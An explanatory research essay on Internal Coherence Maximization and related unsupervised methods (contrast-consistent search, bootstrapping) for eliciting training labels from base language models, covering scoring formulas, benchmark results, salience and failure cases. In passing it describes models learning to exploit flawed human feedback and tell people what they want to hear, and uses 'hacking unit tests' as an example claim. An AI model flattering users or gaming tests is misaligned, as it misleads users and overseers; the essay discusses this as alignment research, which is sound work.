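# Training labels from a language model's own consistency: where the method fails on subjective, personal and poorly represented concepts

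## How a model's own consistency is turned into training labels

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) uses a language model to label a data set without any answers from people. A search procedure tries out labels and keeps those that fit together best according to the model, and developers then train on them as they would on human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced ICM and tested it on three standard benchmarks. ICM came close to the benchmarks' own answer keys on two and beat crowdsourced human labels on the third. The method is a form of elicitation, which means getting a model to use a concept or skill it already has rather than teaching it a new one. Its success therefore depends on whether the model has the intended concept and identifies it as the one the task is about.

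### Models, labels and rewards

A language model starts out as a pretrained model, or base model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers feed it billions or trillions of examples and adjust its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, as it makes mistakes. At this stage it learns to predict how a text goes on, so the result continues text and is not yet an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B supplies the name George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained further as an assistant, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

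A label is the answer attached to one example in a data set, and gold labels are the ones a benchmark treats as correct. A base model can be used as a classifier because, at each step, it computes a probability for every possible next word. For example, a prompt might ask which cities get less rainfall than Boston, give the claim that San Francisco and Los Angeles do, and end with "I think this Claim is". The model's label for that claim is whichever of "True" and "False" has the higher probability as the next word.

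Asking in this way with no worked examples in the prompt is zero-shot prompting. In few-shot prompting, the prompt first shows some labelled examples, from which the model infers the task. Many-shot prompting uses as many examples as the prompt can hold. These methods leave the model's weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes them by training the model further on labelled examples, so that it can then do the task without any in the prompt.

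Labels matter for AI assistants chiefly because they are used to train reward models. Lambert describes the usual recipe in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow users' questions. They then collect human judgments about which of two responses is better and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, in which the assistant produces responses, the reward model scores them, and the assistant is adjusted towards responses that score well. Because the scores depend on the labels, the assistant picks up the labels' errors as well as their correct judgments.

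People can supply such labels only for work they can judge. Wen and colleagues point out that when a task is too hard for the annotators, the model can learn to copy their mistakes or exploit flaws in their feedback. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, the team's shorter summary of the work, warns that ordinary training might then produce models that tell people what they want to hear even when it is wrong. Some tasks are already too hard for annotators. The team's hired annotators did far worse than a language model at guessing a blogger's gender from a post. ICM is based on the hope that a pretrained model has already formed good concepts of truth, mathematical correctness and helpfulness from its training text, so it doesn't need human answers to learn them.

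### What makes one set of labels better than another

ICM needs a way to score a proposed set of labels without looking at any answer key. Call the labelled data set D, with examples x₁, x₂ and so on and a label y for each. The main part of the score is mutual predictability. ICM hides one label, puts all the other labelled examples into the prompt, and reads off the probability the model gives to the hidden label. It does this for each example in turn and adds up the logarithms:

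P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples in D)

The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability shrinks. P(D) is therefore at most zero, and it gets close to zero only if every label is nearly certain given the rest. Four labels that the model would each predict with probability 0.9 give a total of −0.42, while four with probability 0.5 give −2.77. A high score indicates that the labels look as if one rule produced them and that the model can infer that rule.

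Mutual predictability measures how well the model predicts each label given all the other labeled examples. A related measure, joint coherence, is the log probability of the whole set of labels taken one after another, so each label is predicted given only the examples before it. Some papers use "coherence" for both.

Labeling every example "True" exploits a loophole in this kind of score. A base model that has just read a hundred examples ending in "True" will expect "True" after the next one, more or less regardless of what the example is about. The model can then predict each hidden label with almost complete certainty, so P(D) is near its maximum even though the labels contain no information.

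To block this, ICM adds a second term for logical consistency, meaning simple rules that a set of labels must obey. For mathematics problems, two solutions with different final answers cannot both be correct. For comparisons, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. The term counts violations over all pairs of examples:

I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

Here c has to be 1 when two labels clash and 0 when they do not. The whole score is

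U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where α is a number that sets how much predictability counts against contradictions. Wen and colleagues begin with α = 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 if the search is going too slowly. Taken as written, the formula makes contradictions cheap. At α = 50 one clashing pair, which the double sum counts twice, costs no more than a drop of 0.04 in the total log probability. This is probably why the team found that maximizing U alone still left many contradictions, and why the search includes a separate step to repair them.

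### Four claims about honesty and unit tests

A small example from the paper shows the two terms at work. The data set has four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

(Unit tests are small programs that check whether a piece of code works. Hacking them means making them pass without doing the job.) Four claims with two possible labels each allow sixteen labellings. Claims 1 and 2 are opposites, so exactly one of them can be true, as with claims 3 and 4. That leaves four labellings, none of which marks all four claims True.

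| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | What they amount to | How they score |
|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | Honesty and correct code are the harmless options | Highest |
| True, False, True, False | Lying and hacked tests are the harmless options | Lower: one rule fits, but the model finds these labels unlikely |
| False, True, True, False | Honesty is harmless, and so is hacking tests | Low: the two halves predict each other badly |
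| True, False, False, True | Lying is harmless, and so is correct code | Low, for the same reason |

The bottom two rows score lower than the first because a model with an ordinary notion of harm, once shown that honesty counts as harmless, will predict that correct code does too. The second row's labels do follow a single rule, "say True to the more harmful thing", so a reader who saw only the pattern could predict each label from the rest. This row scores lower than the first because the claims use the word "harmless", and the model already gives a higher probability to claims 2 and 4 both being true than to both being false. The first row therefore wins partly because its labels fit one another and partly because of how the model interprets the task's wording. If the wording suggested some other concept, a different labelling could win under the same scoring.

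### The search

With two possible labels, n examples can be labelled in 2ⁿ ways, which is too many to score for a data set of a thousand examples or more. ICM therefore looks for a good labelling rather than the best one. Its search is based on simulated annealing. Early on, it often accepts changes that lower the score, so that it does not get stuck. It accepts such changes less often as a parameter called the temperature falls.

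The search begins by picking a few examples, typically eight, and labelling them at random. This worked better than starting with no labels or with a full set. With no labelled examples, the model has too little context to understand the task and performs near chance. When the search started from a full set, whether random or taken from zero-shot answers, it often got stuck on a poor labelling. Eight examples show the model what the task looks like and add only a little noise. Even when all eight labels were wrong, the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the TruthfulQA benchmark dropped only moderately.

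The search can correct early mistakes because each step may draw either a new example or one it has already labelled. It is about 100 times more likely to draw a new example if that example is logically related to a labelled one, such as another solution to the same problem. The model then gives the drawn example whichever label it finds more probable given all the current labels.

The algorithm then repairs contradictions between labels. In an illustration from Wen and colleagues, the current labels call both "5 + 5 = 8" and "3 + 4 = 7" true, and the model now labels "5 + 5 = 10" true, which contradicts the first label. The algorithm lists the consistent ways to label the contradictory pair, computes the score U for each, and adopts the best one if it improves U. Here it can keep "5 + 5 = 8" as true and label "5 + 5 = 10" false, or do the reverse. The reverse scores higher because it fits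 better with "3 + 4 = 7" under the concept of correct arithmetic. The algorithm makes this repair before deciding whether to keep the new label. Otherwise, it would reject a correct label for contradicting several wrong ones.

Finally the algorithm compares the repaired set with the old one. Let Δ be the change in U. If Δ is positive, the new set replaces the old. If not, it still does so with probability exp(Δ/T), where T is the temperature. At step n,

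T = max(0.01, 10 / (1 + 0.99 · log n))

which is 10 at the first step and about 1.3 at the thousandth.

Each additional example adds another negative term to P(D), so a new label tends to lower U unless it makes the existing labels easier to predict. With α = 50 and no change in how predictable the existing labels are, a label that the model gives a probability of 0.9 lowers U by about 5.3. The search accepts such a label 59 per cent of the time at the first step and under 2 per cent of the time at the thousandth. A label with probability 0.99 lowers U by only 0.5, and the search still accepts it about two times out of three at the thousandth step. The search should therefore tend to label the easy cases first and use them as worked examples for the hard ones. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues supposed the same when they analysed the algorithm in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised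 techniques*.

In runs on 128 examples, Wen and colleagues needed an average of two to four steps per example. At each step, the model must predict every label in the current set again, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of examples.

### How much the consistency rules contribute

To test whether the rules mattered, the team ran ICM without them. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the results were only moderately worse, because the search seldom gave every example the same label. On Alpaca, where the task is to say which of two responses to a user is better, it did so almost every time. A plausible explanation is that a base model is initially worse at the Alpaca task (its zero-shot accuracy there is about 50 per cent, against 60 on TruthfulQA), so a run of identical labels more easily outweighs the content of the examples.

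Wen and colleagues observe that removing the rules often left the best runs as good as before and mainly made results more erratic. They conclude that ICM succeeds mainly because of mutual predictability and that the rules guard against collapse. Shrivastava and colleagues consider the rules more important. They tested a simpler method that enforces consistency and feeds the model's own predictions back to it as worked examples, without directly optimizing mutual predictability. It closed 83 to 100 per cent of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and many-shot prompting with gold labels, and they conclude that these two steps are the most useful parts of ICM. They note that feeding predictions back may still raise mutual predictability indirectly.

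### Results on three benchmarks

The main experiments used base models from the Llama 3.1 family and turned each benchmark into a set of true-or-false questions.

The TruthfulQA task was to judge whether a proposed answer to a question was correct. The team used the 70-billion-parameter model, with 2,560 examples for training and 1,000 for testing. The GSM8K-verification task was to judge whether a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem was right, including its intermediate steps. For this the team used the 8-billion-parameter model, with 2,560 training and 2,971 test examples. The Alpaca task was to judge whether one response was "more helpful and harmless" than another, again with the 70-billion-parameter model, and had 2,048 training and 933 test examples. For each task, the team used ICM to label the training examples, fine-tuned the base model on those labels, and measured its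 accuracy on the test examples.

| Accuracy, per cent | TruthfulQA | GSM8K-verification | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, zero-shot | 60 | 48 | 50 |
| CCS | 63.0 | 67.0 | 53.0 |
| Fine-tuned on labels from GPT-4o | 81.9 | 75.1 | 65.2 |
| Fine-tuned on ICM labels | 90.9 | 77.0 | 68.0 |
| Fine-tuned on gold labels | 92.0 | 78.1 | – |
| Fine-tuned on crowdsourced human labels | – | – | 65.5 |

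CCS is an earlier unsupervised method that uses only logical consistency to train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in a model's internal activations. GPT-4o is a commercial OpenAI model already heavily trained on human judgments, so its labels indirectly reflect human supervision. ICM beat both on every benchmark and came within about a point of the gold labels on TruthfulQA and GSM8K.

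The researchers write that they first found this too good to be true. They repeated the experiment on several data sets, ran it on a copy of the data from which they had deleted the labels, and had one co-author reproduce the findings with different code on a different model, the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also checked whether fine-tuning works well even with bad labels. To do this, they flipped some correct labels at random until the set was only as accurate as ICM's labels. When used as examples in a prompt, these labels always did clearly worse than ICM's. It seems that ICM's errors are less harmful than random ones because they agree with the model's own understanding of the task.

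The TruthfulQA result needs a qualification because the consistency rule let in some information from the answer key. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the scheme required the model to give the same label to answers with the same gold label. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are among the answers that share a gold label. The model must label all four true or all four false. Since the answers contradict one another, this favours false, even for a city whose label would otherwise be uncertain. It is unclear how much of the 90.9 per cent comes from this, but removing the rule had only a modest effect, which suggests that most of it does not.

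On Alpaca, the answer key is a majority vote among four human annotators, while the crowdsourced training labels come from one annotator per example. ICM's 2.5-point lead means that its labels taught the model to agree with the majority better than single annotators' labels did. This is evidence that ICM's labels are less noisy, but not that they reflect better judgment than humans have.

The gold-label ceiling also depends on the amount of data. When Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned on the full gold-labelled training sets of GSM8K and Alpaca, which are more than ten times larger, accuracy rose by about ten points. They did not run ICM at that size. They attribute the gain to large fine-tuning runs teaching the model something new. If so, a method that only draws out what is already in the model should fall behind.

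### What the three tasks have in common

Many people share the concepts of correct arithmetic, factual truth and helpfulness, which appear throughout the text that models train on. People disagree about borderline cases of helpfulness, but a wide range of training text contains the idea in many forms, so the model learns a concept that the search can find.

The prompts also name the concept. An Alpaca example has the model judge which response is more helpful and harmless, and in the four-claim example a word of this kind settled the choice between a labelling and the same labelling with every label flipped. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs a person to describe the task. When they tested ICM on a private preference for poems that mention the sun, and told the model only to pick the better poem, it did no better than chance.

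Each benchmark also has an accepted answer key. ICM does not need the key to produce its labels, but researchers needed it to score them at 90.9 or 68.0. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) warn in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that methods validated only on benchmarks like GSM8K will probably perform worse in use than their results suggest. Developers most want such methods for tasks that have no answer key, where a set of labels can be perfectly coherent and wrong without anyone noticing.

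## What makes a concept salient to a model

ICM did no better than chance on the private preference for poems about the sun, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the preference not being "salient" to the model. They list as a general limitation that ICM cannot draw out any concept or skill that isn't salient. They don't define the word beyond this example, though salience determines whether ICM gives developers labels they can use for a task or labels for something else.

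Salience here means how readily a model takes a concept to be the one a task is about, given the task description and the inputs. It therefore varies with the inputs and the model. Sentiment may be much more salient in a batch of film reviews than in a batch of tax forms, and the same batch may suggest different concepts to different models. Salience is also comparative, since it depends on what else could account for the labels.

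*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) offers a way to write this down. The paper treats a model that reads labelled examples as if it were weighing hypotheses. For a concept c, its complement c′ and the labelled examples x,

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

Salience is roughly the first term on the right, which is the model's leaning towards c before it sees any labels. The second term is the evidence from the labels. Every label that contradicts c counts against it, but the paper assumes that the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, because this matches how real models behave.

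### Four things that salience is not

A concept can be present in a model without being salient. A model that can write a poem about the sun can surely tell whether a poem mentions it, but ICM failed on the sun poems because nothing in the words "better poem" suggests the sun. A concept must be present to be salient, since a model cannot take a task to be about a concept it doesn't represent.

A probe's ability to read a concept from a model's activations doesn't show that the concept is salient to the model. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried to separate safe from malicious sequences of computer commands. They trained one probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the commands. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 it scored 0.87, where 0.5 is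 chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, so the distinction was readable from the model's activations. The methods that had to find the distinction without labels, in training sets where 99 or 100 per cent of the sequences were safe, never scored above 0.75. Some of that shortfall may come from the methods' design, since several expect a balanced set. But labels guide what a probe learns to detect, so its success can't show that the model would have picked out the same distinction without them.

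Naming the concept in the prompt often helps, but sometimes does very little. When Canavan and colleagues asked for the factual correctness of politicians' statements, most methods still labelled the statements by political leaning. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, measured the effect of naming on two versions of GPT-3. Their prompts contained labelled examples that fitted two features equally well, plus an instruction to use one of them. When the instruction named the less standard feature, such as the length of a review, the version trained to follow instructions used that feature 24.2 percentage points more often, while the base version used it 2.4 points less often. These are old models, and the Alpaca results show that a later base model can make use of the words "helpful and harmless". Still,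 ICM works with base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. A concept can also be salient without being named. With no instruction and only 0 and 1 as labels, both versions of GPT-3 strongly preferred sentiment to length or punctuation.

Finally, a model may be able to learn a concept it would never have guessed if it is shown examples. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) gave base models a dozen short sentences, with the pleasant ones labelled "foo" and the unpleasant ones "bar". The models then labelled a new sentence correctly, although no training text had taught them what "foo" stood for. They already knew the difference between pleasant and unpleasant, so only the pairing was new. ICM can't rely on this ability because it has no correct examples to give the model. It starts from random labels, so it may never find a concept that a dozen correct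 examples would have taught.

### The probability of the true labelling

If nobody supplies the answers, it is puzzling that methods like ICM work at all. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that the answers come in through the pretrained model, which already gives some labellings of a data set a higher probability than others. They score a labelling by its joint coherence, here in base-2 logarithms:

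χ = Σₙ log₂ p(yₙ | xₙ, the labelled examples before it)

The order of the examples makes some difference for a real language model, though it would make none for an ideal reasoner, so Qiu and colleagues treat the formula as an approximation.

χ also measures how briefly a labelling can be described. In coding theory, a message of probability p can be encoded in about −log₂ p bits, so a labelling with χ = −10 takes about ten bits to describe to someone who has the model. A thousand labels that are as unpredictable to the model as fair coin tosses take a thousand bits, while a thousand that follow one familiar rule may take only a handful. Maximizing joint coherence therefore means looking for the labelling with the shortest description.

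This leads to a guarantee. Suppose developers have correct labels for N randomly chosen examples, and choose the labelling of the whole data set that best balances agreement with those labels against length. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N], where G = −2χ\* + log₂ e

and χ\* is the joint coherence of the true labelling. With 1,000 correct labels and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these figures:

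| Bits needed to describe the true labelling | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 60 | 50% |
| 250 | none |

The guarantee weakens as the true labelling becomes less probable under the pretrained model. At 60 bits it guarantees only chance accuracy on a two-way task, and at 250 bits it guarantees nothing. The method might still do well in such cases, but the theory gives no reason to expect it. Qiu and colleagues also say informally that the true labelling must be more coherent than the average labelling the model would produce, though it need not give the most likely answer to each question taken alone. Where this condition fails, they expect that the search may settle on a labelling that is coherent but false.

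The paper's main theorem shows that, among different sources of probabilities, the one closest to the process that generated the data gives the highest lower bound on accuracy. The paper takes this as a reason to use a pretrained model. It also notes that the method with the best lower bound may not be the most accurate, because the bound may be loose and concerns the worst case. Another method could do better on ordinary tasks. The paper does not experimentally compare coherence with other ways of penalizing complicated answers.

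The guarantee assumes N correct labels, but ICM has none, which leaves a larger gap. To close it, Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the pretrained model already carries the information in its training data, so that maximizing coherence alone is equivalent to balancing coherence against correct labels, provided the number of unlabelled examples is right. They support the conjecture with a heuristic argument that relies on two unproved approximations. Until someone proves the conjecture, the theory explains why a probable truth is easier to find but doesn't guarantee that an unsupervised search will find it.

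### Two rules that ICM can hardly tell apart

ICM also maximizes mutual predictability rather than joint coherence. Qiu and colleagues argue that the two measures nearly agree once a model has seen enough examples that more would change little. An idealised case shows that the small remaining difference can still matter.

A hypothetical model that reasons exactly by probability has to label 100 pairs of poems. Before it sees any labels, it gives a weight of 1/2 to the rule "choose the better poem" and 1/1000 to the rule "choose the poem that mentions the sun". Neither rule has borderline cases. The model spreads the remaining weight evenly over all 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings.

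| | "Better poem" | "Mentions the sun" |
|---|---|---|
| Prior weight | 1/2 | 1/1000 |
| Joint coherence of its 100 labels | −1 bit | about −10 bits |
| Mutual predictability of its 100 labels | about 0 | about 0 |

Joint coherence reflects the prior weights, since log₂(1/2) is −1 and log₂(1/1000) is about −10. The sun rule loses nearly all of its ten bits early. If the rules disagree about the first pair, the first twelve sun labels account for 9.8 of those bits, because the model does not yet predict them reliably. After that, it predicts the labels with near certainty, and the other 88 together account for less than a fifth of a bit.

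Mutual predictability leaves out this opening stretch because it hides each label in turn and shows the model the other 99, which are more than enough to identify either rule. The model therefore predicts every hidden label with near certainty. Both totals fall short of zero by less than 10⁻²⁴ bits, a gap that stays negligible when ICM multiplies it by an α of 50. The initial 500-fold difference in probability between the rules therefore has almost no effect on ICM's objective. A hundred labels can outweigh the wording of the task, but in the earlier example with four claims about honesty and unit tests, the wording could still affect the score because three other labels were too few.

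### What decides instead

If the objective doesn't favour the salient concept, something else must explain ICM's success with truth and helpfulness, most likely the search. In the first steps of the search, the model has only about eight random starting labels to go on, so the prior weights still affect its predictions.

Suppose, more realistically, that the model allows each rule to be wrong 10 per cent of the time. Wherever the two rules disagree, a single label shifts the odds between them by a factor of nine. The better-poem rule starts 500 to 1 ahead, so the sun rule needs a net lead of three labels to overtake it (9³ is 729). If the rules disagree about all eight starting examples, at least six of the eight random labels must agree with the sun rule, which has a 37 in 256 chance of happening, or about one in seven. Otherwise, the model labels the next pair by its ordinary idea of a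 good poem, which adds evidence for that idea, and the search continues in the same direction.

ICM's robustness to random starting labels on TruthfulQA fits this account. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Wen and colleagues found that random starting labels led to about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation between runs. Random labels should matter little when one concept has a large head start, and far more when two concepts start about level.

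The order of the search matters too, because each accepted label becomes evidence for the next. Only examples on which two concepts differ can separate them, so a few such labels early on can settle the outcome. Qiu and colleagues saw drift in a related procedure, in which a model repeatedly rewrites each of its answers with its other answers in view. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku twelve science questions and four emotional ones. Over 2,048 rounds, the science answers took on the style of the emotional answers, and the one on photosynthesis came to include the phrase "sacred invitation". The emotional answers hardly changed, although they were outnumbered three to one. The team describes the set-up as lightly cherry-picked and got less consistent results from two other set-ups, so this shows only that the most coherent end point can be one that the task didn't call for.

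Real models also learn some rules better than others. Suppose that, with 99 examples in view, a model predicts better-poem labels with a probability of 0.9 and sun labels with 0.99, since a word is easier to check than quality. Mutual predictability is then about −15 bits for quality and −1.5 for the sun, so the sun labels score much higher on ICM's objective. They would score higher even on joint coherence, at roughly −11 bits compared with −16 for quality. Scores of this kind favour a clear-cut concept over a vague one, whichever the developers intended. But ICM did no better than chance on the sun poems, so either its search never got close to the sun labels or the model learned the rule less well than these figures assume.

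### Recognising a task and learning one

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much of ICM's success comes from the model recognising a familiar task. They rebuilt parts of ICM as separate methods that need less compute and tested each on the same data sets.

The simplest approach was to put randomly labelled examples in the prompt. On Alpaca, a single one brought the base model within a percentage point of its accuracy with gold-labelled examples. Four of them raised accuracy by about 10 points on GSM8K and 13 on TruthfulQA, compared with zero-shot prompting. Random labels contain no information about which answers are right. The examples probably help by showing the model what the inputs look like and what form an answer takes, which would be enough for it to recognise a kind of judgment it can already make.

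Recognition didn't fully explain the results. On GSM8K, accuracy levelled off at about 61 per cent with random labels, but reached about 68 per cent with sixteen gold-labelled examples. When guessing a blogger's gender, the model did significantly worse with random labels than with no examples.

Enforcing consistency among the zero-shot labels made up much of the shortfall. If a mathematics problem had several solutions with different final answers, the researchers marked at most one as true, the one in which the model had the most confidence. Fine-tuning on these labels almost matched fine-tuning on gold labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA. The technique needs several candidate answers to the same problem, so the researchers applied it to the training examples but not when testing the fine-tuned models.

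Bootstrapping uses the model's own predictions as its worked examples. The team put zero-shot predictions into prompts of eight examples, then used the resulting labels in prompts of 128. Each round brought TruthfulQA closer to the result with gold labels, while GSM8K took two rounds to improve much. On the gender task, one round matched gold labels, even though random labels had hurt performance there. Further rounds added a point or two at most. Keeping only the most confident predictions helped TruthfulQA in the first round and otherwise made little difference.

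The full gold-labelled sets brought a ten-point gain on GSM8K and Alpaca, but these methods mostly gained nothing from the same number of unlabelled examples. Some collapsed to between 50 and 55 per cent within one or two passes through the data. Generating one fixed set of labels in advance prevented the collapse, but the extra examples still brought no improvement. This fits the view that self-generated labels mainly help a model recognise a task, which takes only a few examples.

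Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. They ran the published code on Alpaca, where label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 before the search had finished a batch of 256. On the gender task it reached 65 per cent and fell to 60. Wen's team confirmed that these were the settings used for the published results, and other researchers told Shrivastava's team of similar problems. Stopping at the peak would have avoided the drop on Alpaca, but finding the peak requires correct labels, which the method is supposed to do without. Qiu and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when a 1-billion-parameter model rewrote its own GSM8K answers. Accuracy averaged 25 per cent at the start and 36 at the end, while the best round of each run averaged 46.

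One of ICM's developers had replicated the original results with separate code on another model, so these failures don't invalidate them. But the failures suggest that the search is less stable than the published averages imply. The search also took hours on four high-end processors to label 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter model, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

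Formatting also accounts for part of ICM's apparent advantage. The original prompts ended with a stray space. Llama models normally attach the space to the front of the next word, so after a loose space they tend to predict a number. For example, "The capital of France is" leads to Paris, but adding a space at the end leads to a distance in kilometres. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy a little and random-label prompting somewhat more. On the gender task, Shrivastava and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of about 75 per cent, compared with about 65 in the original paper. They weren't sure why their figure was higher, but thought formatting might be part of the reason. The gap between the untrained model and gold-labelled prompting was then only three points, compared with about fifteen in the original paper, which left less for ICM to elicit.

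Gao and Gao separated recognition from learning inside the model. They labeled sentences "animal" or "food", then swapped the labels so that "food" followed sentences about animals. They compared the two versions to split the model's preference for the right answer into a part that follows the examples and a part that follows the meanings of the words. In three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, the two parts were similar in size, with 2.7 to 2.9 units of log odds for the examples and 2.2 to 2.7 for the word meanings. With swapped labels, the parts had opposite effects and nearly cancelled out. They also relied on largely different components of the network.

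For ICM, this would mean that the words "True", "False" and "harmless" help the model label a familiar task correctly, even when some of the labels in the prompt are wrong. Such words don't help with a private taste, which the model would have to learn from the labelled examples. In ICM, those labels are the model's own guesses.

### The charge of circularity

A sceptic could object that "salient" is only a name for the cases where the method worked, and some of the evidence is open to that objection. Canavan and colleagues added irrelevant features to mathematics problems and found that a character's stated opinion lowered accuracy by more than ten points for most methods, extra punctuation by less than five and a change of tense by less than two. They proposed that the opinion was the most salient of the three. They may well be right, but they inferred its salience from the drop in accuracy,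 so salience can't independently explain the drop.

The objection applies less to the sun poem task. Wen and colleagues designed that task so that ICM would fail, reasoning in advance that nothing in the description could reveal the preference, and ICM did fail. But their prediction covers an extreme case and doesn't help with concepts that are somewhat salient. A measure of salience taken before ICM runs would answer the objection if it predicted ICM's accuracy across a range of tasks.

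Two years before ICM appeared, Si and colleagues measured which of two features was more salient to GPT-3. They showed it sixteen examples whose labels fitted both features equally well, such as positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews. They then tested it on 1,200 examples where the features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews, and counted how often it followed each feature. This measures a preference between two named concepts without any search for labels, but the result applies only to that pair. On a set of online comments, the GPT-3 models showed no clear preference between toxicity and features such as length or the religion mentioned, while Canavan and colleagues concluded from the same source of comments that toxicity was more salient to Llama than sexual explicitness. A developer using this test must therefore guess in advance which concepts might compete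 with the intended one, and the test will miss any others.

Developers could add examples of a concept to the prompt one at a time and use the formula from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* to estimate how far the model leaned towards the concept before it saw any. Joint coherence gives a similar figure in bits. Developers could collect a few dozen correct labels, average their joint coherence score over several orderings, and compare it with the scores of rival labellings of the same items. In the two-rule case the scores would be −1 and −10, a difference that mutual predictability misses. Developers could also compare random with correct labels in the prompt, as Shrivastava and colleagues did. If random labels work as well, the model recognises the task, whereas if only correct labels help, it is learning the task and its own labels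 are much less likely to be enough.

All of these measures need at least some correct labels, which are hardest to get for the tasks where developers most want ICM. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that needs none, though it comes after the labelling. One model labels texts according to a written instruction. A second model sees only the labelled texts and tries to reconstruct the instruction, and the researchers test how well this reconstruction reproduces the labels on new texts. Developers could apply the check to ICM's labels before any training to get a plain description of the concept the search had found. They would still have to judge whether it was the right concept, because a rule like "longer than the median" passes the test easily. Some concepts are also hard to put into words that another model can use. Spangher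 and colleagues found this especially for concepts tied to identity and social groups, such as "comic voice", and people agreed moderately or highly on 76 per cent of the concepts that the models conveyed poorly.

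## When a more prominent concept displaces the intended one

A model can represent the intended concept and still label the data by a more prominent one. Researchers met this problem before ICM existed, in contrast-consistent search (CCS), the earlier method that ICM beat on all three benchmarks. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) developed CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to extract knowledge from a model even when its output is false. A model that learns to imitate human text will repeat common misconceptions, so they looked for truth in the model's internal activations instead of its output.

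### Contrast-consistent search

CCS pairs each yes-or-no question with both answers. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The researchers run the model on both texts and record its activations at the end of each. The most obvious difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations comes from the final word, so the researchers subtract each group's average from its activations. The remaining difference should mostly reflect which answer is true.

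A probe then turns each activation into a number p between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the text is true. The probe gets no correct answers. Training adjusts it to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

L = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The bracketed part is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could make it zero by always giving 0.5, so the confidence term adds a penalty unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero.

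CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy over ten data sets and five models, compared with 67.2 for zero-shot prompting and 83.7 for a probe trained on correct labels. Misleading prompts also hurt it less. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, zero-shot accuracy in one model fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so they tried both and reported the higher accuracy.

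Burns and colleagues explained the success of CCS by arguing that truth has a consistent structure that few other concepts in a language model share. But they also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which ignores consistency and finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most, and it averaged 70.1 per cent accuracy. They took this as a sign that truth is salient in models. It also raised the possibility that CCS was finding whatever varied most.

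### Why consistency does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could track whether the question has an even number of letters. It would give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the number is even, and the reverse when it is odd. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters and "Are snakes mammals?" has 16, so the probe would give 1 to the "Yes" text for both.

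| Probe | Cats, "Yes" | Cats, "No" | Snakes, "Yes" | Snakes, "No" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Even number of letters | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The letter rule gives the wrong answer about snakes but still reaches the lowest possible loss. All 2ⁿ possible patterns of answers to n questions reach that same loss.

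Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a similar result for imperfect ones. Replacing p with 1 − p for both texts changes a probe's answer to a question. This only flips the sign of p(yes) + p(no) − 1, so the consistency term, which squares it, stays the same. The original confidence term rewards values near 0 but not values near 1, so they corrected it to treat both alike. The corrected term also stays the same after the replacement. Any probe can therefore be turned into one that gives any other pattern of answers at exactly the same loss.

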